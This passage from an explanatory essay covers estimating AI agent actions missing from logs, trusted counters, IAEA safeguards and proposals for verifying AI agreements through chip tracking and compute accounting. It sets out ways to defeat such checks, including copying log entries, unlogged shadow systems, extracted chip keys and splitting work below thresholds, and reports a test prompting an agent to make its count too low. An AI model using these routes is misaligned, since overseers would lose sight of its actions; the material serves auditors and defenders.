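Doerfler and colleagues describe how to make two lists independent by design, using a random sample of the whole population as one of them. Suppose the bank has 10,000 customers and its log shows AI decisions about 600 of them. The regulator investigates 500 customers chosen at random, or 5%, and finds 10 with an AI decision missing from the log. She can estimate that the log lacks such decisions for 10 / 0.05 = 200 customers, whatever caused the omissions. But she needs a complete list of customers and a way to recognise AI decisions that the log doesn't mention.

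### A live test with AI agents

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method on AI agents in five studies and set the criteria for success before each one. The first four studies started with complete logs and simulated losing entries. In the fifth, the logging software itself lost the entries.

For this live test, two programs replayed recorded sessions in which AI agents had worked through queues of tickets. An action was any use of a tool that changed stored data or sent data out. A central service counted every action, so that Theodoro could compare the estimates with the truth. The estimates relied on three other records:

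- the agent software's own reports of its requests
- the access log of the system that received them
- the end state, meaning the data and outgoing messages left when the run was over

The end state missed about 40% of the actions because later ones had overwritten or undone them. The two logs reached storage through relay programs. In the main condition, Theodoro killed both relays at once and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Each run lasted about two minutes and had 316 to 353 actions. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions were in none of the three records.

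The two logs failed together, so the estimate treated them as one list and the end state as the other. Theodoro also widened the 95% interval because an outage removes many neighbouring actions at once. To meet the criterion, these intervals had to contain the true count at least 90% of the time, with enough runs to make that statistically convincing, and fewer than 5% of them could lack an upper limit.

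Theodoro planned 300 runs and excluded 23 for technical faults, such as requests that went out late. In the remaining 277, the interval contained the true count 269 times, or 97%, so the test met its criterion, although Theodoro had predicted that it wouldn't. If the 23 runs count as failures, the success rate falls to just under 90% (269 of 300), which is not enough to show that the method reaches the required rate. Most of the faults occurred around times when the test laptop was asleep or on battery. Twenty of the 23 runs had left full records, and when Theodoro scored these afterwards, 19 of the intervals contained the true count, so the exclusions probably didn't raise the success rate much.

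Without the end state, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimates were on average 54 actions too low. Both logs had lost the same actions in the same outage, so comparing them made each look nearly complete.

When the method used the end state, its estimate of the total was typically off by about 4 actions. But the interval was typically 32 actions wide, while only about 23 actions per run were missing from every record. The method therefore estimated the total well but the number of missing actions only roughly. This is decent evidence that it can work after an ordinary outage, though it comes from one set-up on one laptop. The 277 runs also reused the same 216 sessions, so they were not fully independent.

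### Failures in the earlier studies

In the simulated studies, the 95% intervals held the true count about 95% of the time when the logs lost entries one by one at random and Theodoro could match records exactly. Other conditions gave much worse results:

| Problem | Intervals that held the true count |
|---|---|
| Matching records by what the action did, in an office task | 89% |
| The same, in a computer infrastructure task | 40% |
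| A batch tool whose separate actions no log listed | 76% |
| Logs that lost all the entries from one script together | 47% |
| Logs that lost entries 20% more often for actions invisible in the end state | 19% |
| Logs that lost 12 actions in a row | 56% |

Matching by effect fails because an agent may do the same thing twice. If it sends two identical reminders and each log records a different one, an auditor may take them for a single reminder that both logs recorded. Ten such false matches in the example with 250 actions would raise the overlap to 130 and lower the estimate to 231.

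The batch tool let the agent run a script with many actions in a single request. The agent took 86% of its 1,283 actions this way, but each log recorded only the request. In 99.5% of the trials, the method still estimated that some actions were missing. These estimates did not indicate the hidden channel, because the method also estimated that actions were missing in every trial without the batch tool.

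Loss that depends on the kind of action is harder to notice. When the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the end state couldn't show, the intervals barely widened, yet four out of five missed the true count. When the logs lost actions in blocks, wider intervals did help, and 95% of them again contained the true count in the office task. Theodoro therefore used wider intervals in the live test.

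### The six conditions

Theodoro concludes that the estimate can be relied on only under six conditions:

1. No trusted counter is available. If one is, the auditor should read it instead.
2. The auditor can match records of the same action exactly, for example by an identifier that the AI model can't change.
3. At least two logs list the separate actions in every channel, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
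4. One of the records is of a different kind from the others, as the end state was.
5. The actions that the logs lose together are as likely as any others to appear in that different record.
6. The interval allows for losses in blocks.

The live test met these conditions together and didn't test them one at a time. An auditor can't check them from the estimate, because it is calculated from actions that appear in at least one record, while the third and fifth conditions also concern actions that appear in none. She has to study the system to learn which programs can act, which routes their actions can take, who writes each log, and which logs could fail together. Theodoro offers a tool that checks part of this from a map of the logs, but it can't check whether the map is accurate.

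### When a counter is better

If every action must take a number from a trusted counter, the missing actions can be counted instead of estimated. When the counter stands at 250 and the logs hold 230 different actions, exactly 20 are missing, and the numbers absent from the logs show where they belong. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues) presents a small piece of trusted hardware that consists of little more than a key and a counter that never goes down. The security module for German cash registers also has such a counter. According to BSI, its numbering restarts at 0 after a key change, so an inspector also needs the last number issued under the old key.

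Theodoro compared the estimate with one from a weaker counter, whose numbers are lost when their log entries are lost. With that counter, an auditor has to guess how many actions came after the last surviving number. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true count. These simulations used new random losses, so two of the figures for the estimate differ slightly from those above.

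| How the logs lost actions | Estimate | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| One by one, at random | 95% | 94% |
| 20% more often for actions invisible in the end state | 25% | 95% |
| In blocks of 12 | 57% | 0% |
| At random, while 5% of actions bypassed the counter | 93% | 0.2% |

A counter that the auditor can read directly would also handle the blocks, because its last number includes every action that was assigned a number. No counter includes actions that bypass it. The estimate did well in the last row because those actions could still appear in the agent's own log and in the end state. The bank should therefore use a counter wherever it can force every action through one, and keep the estimate for systems that don't share a counter. In the live test, the two programs shared no counter, and an interval based on gaps in the surviving numbers contained the true count in only 34 of the 277 runs.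 That comparison somewhat favours the estimate, because the gap method didn't use the end state.

### If the bank is hiding something

All this evidence concerns logs that lose entries by accident. Nobody tried to hide anything in the live test. In the fourth study, one prompt told the agent how its actions would be counted and asked it to make the count too low. The agent used scripts less often than before and found no new route around the logs. This was a weak test of deliberate hiding, because the agent didn't know which channel was poorly logged. A bank that hides a system chooses its own channels and often designs the logs.

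Such a bank would probably break the third condition first, because that takes the least effort. It could run an undeclared model on a separate machine without connecting it to any log, and it wouldn't have to alter any entries. The estimate would stay at 250 whether that model made 50 decisions or 5,000.

If the bank wanted to hide decisions by the declared agent, it could break the fifth condition by dropping entries for actions that leave no lasting trace, such as advice or a change that it later reversed. It could also break the second condition by giving a hidden action the identifier of an approved one, which would make the two look like one action. Theodoro notes that a hostile program can put any identifier it likes on its records.

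The bank can make the estimate worse by adding true entries. In the original example, 30 actions appear only in the second log. If the bank copies them into the first, the first log holds 230 actions and the overlap grows to 150. The estimate becomes 230 × 150 / 150 = 230, which implies that no actions are missing. Each copied entry describes a real action, so checking entries for accuracy would not reveal the copying. An earlier checkpoint would expose it, unless the bank had fed both logs from the same source from the start.

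Omissions seem to increase when the organisation under scrutiny controls the record. *Strategic Bureaucratic Opacity* (2023) found 46% more underreported police killings in US counties where law enforcement can certify the cause of death than in comparable neighbouring counties. Lum and Ball found that between 68% (in Syria) and 93% (in Kosovo) of pairs of lists of killings tended to include the same victims, which makes estimates of the total too low.

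A regulator who suspects concealment should therefore treat the estimate as a probable minimum. An estimate of 20 missing actions is a good reason to investigate, although failed matches can also raise the estimate. If the estimate is zero, that is very little evidence that no shadow system exists.

She would do better with lists that the bank doesn't write and can't easily predict. Suppose she wants to estimate how many unlogged loans the bank paid into accounts on its own books. She can't use the payment operator's list, because those loans could not appear on it. For loans secured on property, she could compare the land registry with a survey of borrowers, since such a loan could appear in both. But an unsecured loan to a manager's friend, who has good reason not to mention it in a survey, would probably appear in neither.

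## Inspecting for undeclared systems

A hidden AI system has to run on a computer somewhere, so inspectors can look for it even if it isn't on any list. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with this kind of search. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them. They also declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it. The agency assesses separately whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. A declaration is correct if the material it lists is where it should be and stays in peaceful use, and complete if the state has no other nuclear material or activities.

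### How inspectors missed Iraq's programme

Until the early 1990s the IAEA mainly checked correctness. Its basic method, material accounting, works like a stocktake:

`unexplained material = opening stock + received − shipped − closing stock`

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 517 kg, the missing 3 kg could be a measurement error, or somebody could have taken it. Inspectors also check that the state hasn't borrowed material from a second plant to hide a shortage on the day of the visit.

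The accounts can balance at every declared plant while the state enriches uranium at a plant the inspectors don't know about. In an article for the IAEA (2003), Richard Hooper, who managed the reform of the system, explains that the agency had the right to inspect all of a state's nuclear material, but its methods could do little to find what the state hadn't declared. When it began work in each country, it tacitly assumed that the state's first report was complete. Inspections of Iraq's declared material therefore didn't reveal its secret weapons programme, which was discovered only in the early 1990s.

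### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA responded with a reform called Programme 93+2. It led to the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that the agency's board approved in May 1997 and that states can sign on top of their basic safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA, the strengthened system has several new elements:

| New element | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Information and access from uranium mines to nuclear waste | Material that leaves the declared chain |
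| Short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site | Secret work next to a declared plant |
| Information on nuclear research | Experiments with no declared purpose |
| Reports on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment | Machines that no declared plant needs |
| Environmental samples, including from undeclared places | Traces of undeclared processing |

Inspectors also compare the buildings with the declared designs, and analysts add satellite images, scientific papers, news reports and information from other governments. They evaluate the evidence for the whole country, because what looks innocent at one plant may not fit with evidence from elsewhere. Suppose a state declares one small research reactor, but it has imported enough special pumps for an enrichment plant, its scientists have published on enrichment, and a dust sample from a laboratory contains enriched uranium.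 Each fact could have a harmless explanation, so the agency asks the state to explain them and checks whether the answers agree. It also examines every plausible way the state could obtain material for a weapon.

The hardest case is a state that already has a large nuclear programme when inspections begin, because the agency must reconstruct years of past production. Hooper contrasts South Africa, which cooperated through a long and eventually successful review, with North Korea, which cooperated until problems surfaced. In 2003 the agency still couldn't say whether North Korea's first report was complete. Such reviews may require interviews and visits that the state has no legal duty to allow.

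States that pass the completeness check get fewer routine checks. For these states, the agency extended its target time for detecting a diversion of plutonium in spent reactor fuel from three months to a year. Anyone who diverted this plutonium would still have to process it, and the agency now had evidence that the state had no secret plant for doing so. A bank regulator could similarly make fewer routine checks on banks that open all their systems to inspection.

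### How often the agency reaches a finding of completeness

When the IAEA is satisfied on both points, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. According to a statement by the EU (2026) to the agency's board, the IAEA drew this conclusion for 2025 for 75 of the 138 states with both agreements in force (54%) and was still evaluating the other 63. For 2024, the IAEA had reported 75 of 137.

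The agency can decline to draw the conclusion without accusing a state of anything. Ukraine didn't get it for 2025 because of conditions outside its control during Russia's invasion, though the agency found no sign of weapons work there. For most states still under evaluation, the agency can say that the declared material stayed in peaceful use, which is like confirming that every entry in a log is accurate without confirming that the log is complete.

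The agency put a lot of work into these findings. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists the agency's 2025 totals as nearly 3,000 field checks, nearly 1,000 samples, more than 2,800 satellite images and more than 24,000 verified seals, with nearly 1,400 cameras in operation. Even so, nearly half the states with both agreements had no finding of completeness.

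China and the United States, which have the leading AI developers, are not among the 138. Because they are recognised nuclear-weapon states, their agreements with the agency are voluntary, and its conclusions cover only selected facilities in each country. The agency's work in the two countries therefore provides no precedent for an AI agreement that required each of them to prove it had no undeclared systems.

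The founders of nuclear inspection didn't expect it to provide certainty. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) quotes a 1945 declaration in which the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada warned that no safeguards could by themselves guarantee that an aggressive nation would not build atomic weapons.

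### Searching for hidden AI chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted the IAEA's two findings to large-scale AI, which they define as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. Inspectors would have to verify four things:

1. The declared work happened as described.
2. It complied with the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
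4. There are no undeclared data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

High-end AI chips are easier for inspectors to track than training data, algorithms or electricity. The chips fill whole buildings, whereas large training datasets and algorithms take up little space. The chips also have fewer uses than electricity, which has countless uses besides AI.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also advises inspectors to track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, but a missing chip is hard to tell from other computer equipment at a distance. Owners would register their chips, inspectors would count a random sample at each site, and cameras would watch for chips leaving. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors track random samples of chips from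 the factory to their destruction.

Tracking new chips is easier than finding old ones. Millions of AI chips were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and the two knew of no central record of the chips' locations. Inspectors would face the problem the IAEA had in South Africa, where the nuclear program had run for many years before the first inspection.

The main methods differ in what they could find and how soon they could start:

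| Method | What it could find | How to evade it | Readiness, by the proposals' own estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, inspections and cameras | Chips missing from declared sites | Use chips sold before the registry began | Possible at once, if states allow access |
| Chips that report their own location | Chips that have moved | Extract a chip's secret key | At least two years of work |
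| Checks of a site's design | Hidden rooms in declared data centres | Build elsewhere | No major research needed |
| Satellite images and power-grid data | Large undeclared data centres | Build underground or use many small sites | Usable now, but only as support |
| Interviews and reports from staff | Anything the staff know about | Use a small, loyal team | Little preparation needed |

To report its location, a chip would answer signals from servers around the world. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 km from the server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key. If somebody extracts the key, another machine can answer from the declared site while the chip works elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips probably couldn't protect their keys against the most capable governments. A separate secure processor, sealed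 in a tamper-proof box with each chip, might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres might succeed if it only had to find sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they doubt it would find smaller ones. Baker and colleagues also consider satellite images a supplement to other methods. Still, hiding a site from one detection method can expose it to another. A state that builds a data centre under water to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and that company's employees could report it.

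Both proposals draw on existing research and expert opinion, so they are better evidence of what inspectors could try than of how often they would succeed. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they reviewed need years of development. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, but they think methods that rely on staff could provide some assurance much sooner.

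### Accounting for the work of declared chips

Even if inspectors know where every chip is, they still have to find out what the chips did. In compute accounting, an inspector compares the total working time of a site's chips with the time that the declared work should have taken. One version that Baker and colleagues describe uses this formula:

`chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)`

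Utilisation is the share of its theoretical peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that all run for 30 days, for a total of 72 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak speed of 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. The owner declares a training run of 10^26 operations, and the inspector assumes 40% utilisation. At that rate, the run would take about 69.4 million chip-hours. That leaves 2.6 million unaccounted for, equivalent to about 3,500 chips running for the full 30 days.

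If the inspector assumes 41% utilisation instead, the unexplained work rises to the amount about 5,900 chips would do. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the equipment and the software, so the inspector can't look up the right figure. If she sets it too low, an owner with better software can finish the declared work early and use the spare time in secret, but setting it too high will make an honest owner with slow software seem to be hiding something.

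Power meters can help, because chips use more electricity when they do more computation. But the energy per operation varies with the task, the temperature and the age of the chip. An inspector could also rerun random pieces of the declared work on computers she trusts. This tests whether the owner described that work truthfully, but it doesn't reveal work the owner left out.

At the 100,000-chip site, even a 1% error leaves 1,000 chips' worth of work unexplained, or 720,000 chip-hours a month.

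### Why decisions are harder to find than training runs

An undeclared training run that needs 20,000 chips for three months is too large to fit within a 1% error at that site. But a system that recommends whom to lend to, dismiss or investigate needs far fewer chips. If a server with eight chips could assess one loan application a minute, it would finish the bank's 2,400 applications for March in 40 hours. The 1,000 unexplained chips would be enough for 125 such servers, which could assess 5.4 million applications a month.

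Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small uses of an AI model could go undetected within the margin of error of power measurements, and that it isn't clear whether an advanced model has to run at large scale to be dangerous. They avoid a much lower threshold because it would cover too many ordinary computers. By their figures, 100 high-end gaming processors have the computing power of 33 AI chips of the same generation, so a threshold of a few dozen AI chips could mean inspecting people's homes.

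The bank may not need any AI chips of its own. If a branch manager asks an outside company's chatbot about loan applications, the chips are in that company's data centre, and the company may have declared them all. The chip inspection would find nothing wrong, because the undeclared part is the bank's use of the answers.

Compute accounting is more useful for decisions that take a lot of work. An AI developer might run thousands of agents on long research tasks and promise to log each task. An inspector could then set an upper limit on the number missing from the log:

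`most unlogged tasks possible = unexplained chip-hours / fewest chip-hours per task`

If every task needs at least 50 chip-hours, 720,000 unexplained chip-hours could account for at most 14,400 unlogged tasks. That is still a lot, but it would rule out a second workforce of agents as large as the declared one. For loan applications at eight chip-minutes each, the limit is the same 5.4 million as before, which is too high to be useful to a regulator checking a bank with 2,400 applications. The limit also applies only to the inspected site, so the developer could run more tasks on rented chips elsewhere.

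The nuclear approach works because every bomb needs material that is hard to make and leaves physical traces. Large training runs similarly need scarce chips. Decisions don't depend on any scarce material, so inspectors searching for an undeclared decision system have to start from other evidence.

The inspector's other methods carry over better. She can compare the bank's declared network plan with its actual connections, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant with its design, and look for programs that can reach the lending system but aren't on the plan. Short-notice access to all the bank's offices would let her see which tools the staff have open, and supplier records might show that a branch pays for an undeclared AI service. Like the IAEA's analysts, she should combine the evidence from all the branches. A branch that answers applications in two minutes may just be efficient, but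 if it also pays for an undeclared service and its refusals all use the same phrases, she has good reason to question the manager.

### What several checks can do together

Suppose an inspector has three checks that each catch half of all violations. If they succeed or fail independently, a violation escapes all three only one time in eight:

`P(detection) = 1 − (1 − 0.5)^3 = 87.5%`

Now suppose the three checks share a blind spot, and none can detect the 40% of violations that involve small systems on rented chips. For each check to catch half of all violations on its own, it must catch five-sixths of the other 60%. If the checks are otherwise independent, together they catch about 99.5% of that group, but only 59.7% of all violations. Adding more checks with the same blind spot cannot raise the figure above 60%. If violators learn about the blind spot, they can all move to small systems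 on rented chips and escape detection.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices that record the chips' communications or power use, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. They describe the layers as largely independent, which seems too optimistic for the last three, because one small, loyal team could evade both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and would leave a spy with few people to recruit.

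The more insiders a project has, the more likely it is that one of them will report a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff. If each independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. With three people, the chance would be 3%. A secret training run on the scale of GPT-4 would probably need many people who understood its purpose, but a branch manager can use a private chatbot alone. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, even large projects may have fewer people who could report them.

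More checks also do little good if they all cover the same way of cheating. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared data centres but only 20% of undeclared data centres. A state that wants to cheat will build an undeclared one, so its chance of being caught is close to 20%. Baker and colleagues therefore judge an inspection system by its weakest part. In this example, inspectors should spend any extra money on searching for undeclared sites, even though they understand the declared ones much better.

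A violator can also split the work between sites to keep each part below the inspection threshold. If the threshold is 5,000 chips, a state might hide 3,000 at a declared site and 3,000 at an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each search at half the total that matters. An agent could similarly avoid human approval by splitting a large loan into smaller ones.

### Inspections and secrets

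AI companies have good reason to fear inspectors. An inspector who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could give a rival the result of years of work. An inspector's device for measuring power use could also contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage.

Baker and colleagues offer several replies. The owner and the inspector could both approve a simple device in advance, and the owner could take apart a random sample of the devices to look for extra parts. Inspectors could read the meters on site while the owner's staff watch. Tests of a model could run on computers that both sides have secured and return only "pass" or "fail", which is far too short to contain the weights. The UK AI Security Institute has used a related technique in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

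However, this protection depends on how secure the hardware is. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technology for confidential computing and related security functions. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more physical access. The inspections that could start soonest are therefore also the most intrusive, so the objection is strongest now and should weaken if secure devices become available.

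It is much weaker against a simple count of chips. The locations of data centres are less sensitive than the models inside them, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### When the door stays closed

Inspectors may also be refused entry. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium in Iran since June 2025. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential November report that Iran had not let inspectors into an enrichment plant or shown them its design plans. The agency had verified some of the 440 kg before, so it knows roughly what it can no longer check. But if a state refuses access to an undeclared site, inspectors may not know what to look for.

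Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal a violation in itself, and note that nuclear inspectors may treat refusal as a sign of a deeper violation. For unclear cases, they propose that the inspector first request an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then demand access she wouldn't normally have. In extreme cases, she could demand that the owner switch off some chips while she investigates.

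A rule against refusing inspection gives the inspector grounds for a penalty, but she still doesn't know what is in the room she was kept out of. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter refusal. If a bank pays €1 million for refusing to open a server room and €50 million for an undeclared lending system, a bank with such a system will refuse.

### A regulator and a rival state

A bank regulator can make access a condition of the bank's licence and may be able to get a court order if the bank refuses. The bank can appeal, but it can't change the law or expel the regulator from the country, whereas a state can change its own laws and expel inspectors. The IAEA can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, but it can't force its way into a locked plant. A rival state that finds a violation can impose sanctions or stop complying itself, which may end the agreement it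 was trying to protect.

Outside records are also less reliable when one state inspects another. A payment operator is fairly independent of the bank it serves, but a government may control its country's payment operators, power companies and chip factories, and could order them all to support the same false account. Inspectors would have to rely more on records from abroad, such as a foreign manufacturer's list of the chips it exported.

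Employees take a greater risk in reporting a violation when the violator is their own government. Baker and colleagues suggest that staff regularly visit a building that the inspectors control, and that all visits be the same length, so the government can't tell who reported something. A bank employee can usually contact the regulator from home, although she may still fear for her job.

In other ways, a rival state has an advantage over a bank regulator. It may have spy satellites, informants and intercepted messages, while the regulator normally has to work through legal channels. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But intelligence that one state won't explain to the others may not convince them.

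Choosing an inspector involves a compromise. A rival's inspectors know what to look for but might steal secrets. An international body is easier to trust, but it takes longer to set up and has no spies of its own. Baker and colleagues suggest combining the two, such as in a national inspection office that hires citizens of neutral countries to conduct interviews.

Finally, a state that discovers a hidden system abroad has to work out who is responsible, since a company may have broken the agreement on its government's orders or without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments to report violations on their own territory. A government that reports a violation promptly probably wasn't involved, but its rivals have reason to suspect it if it stays silent about a large undeclared data centre.
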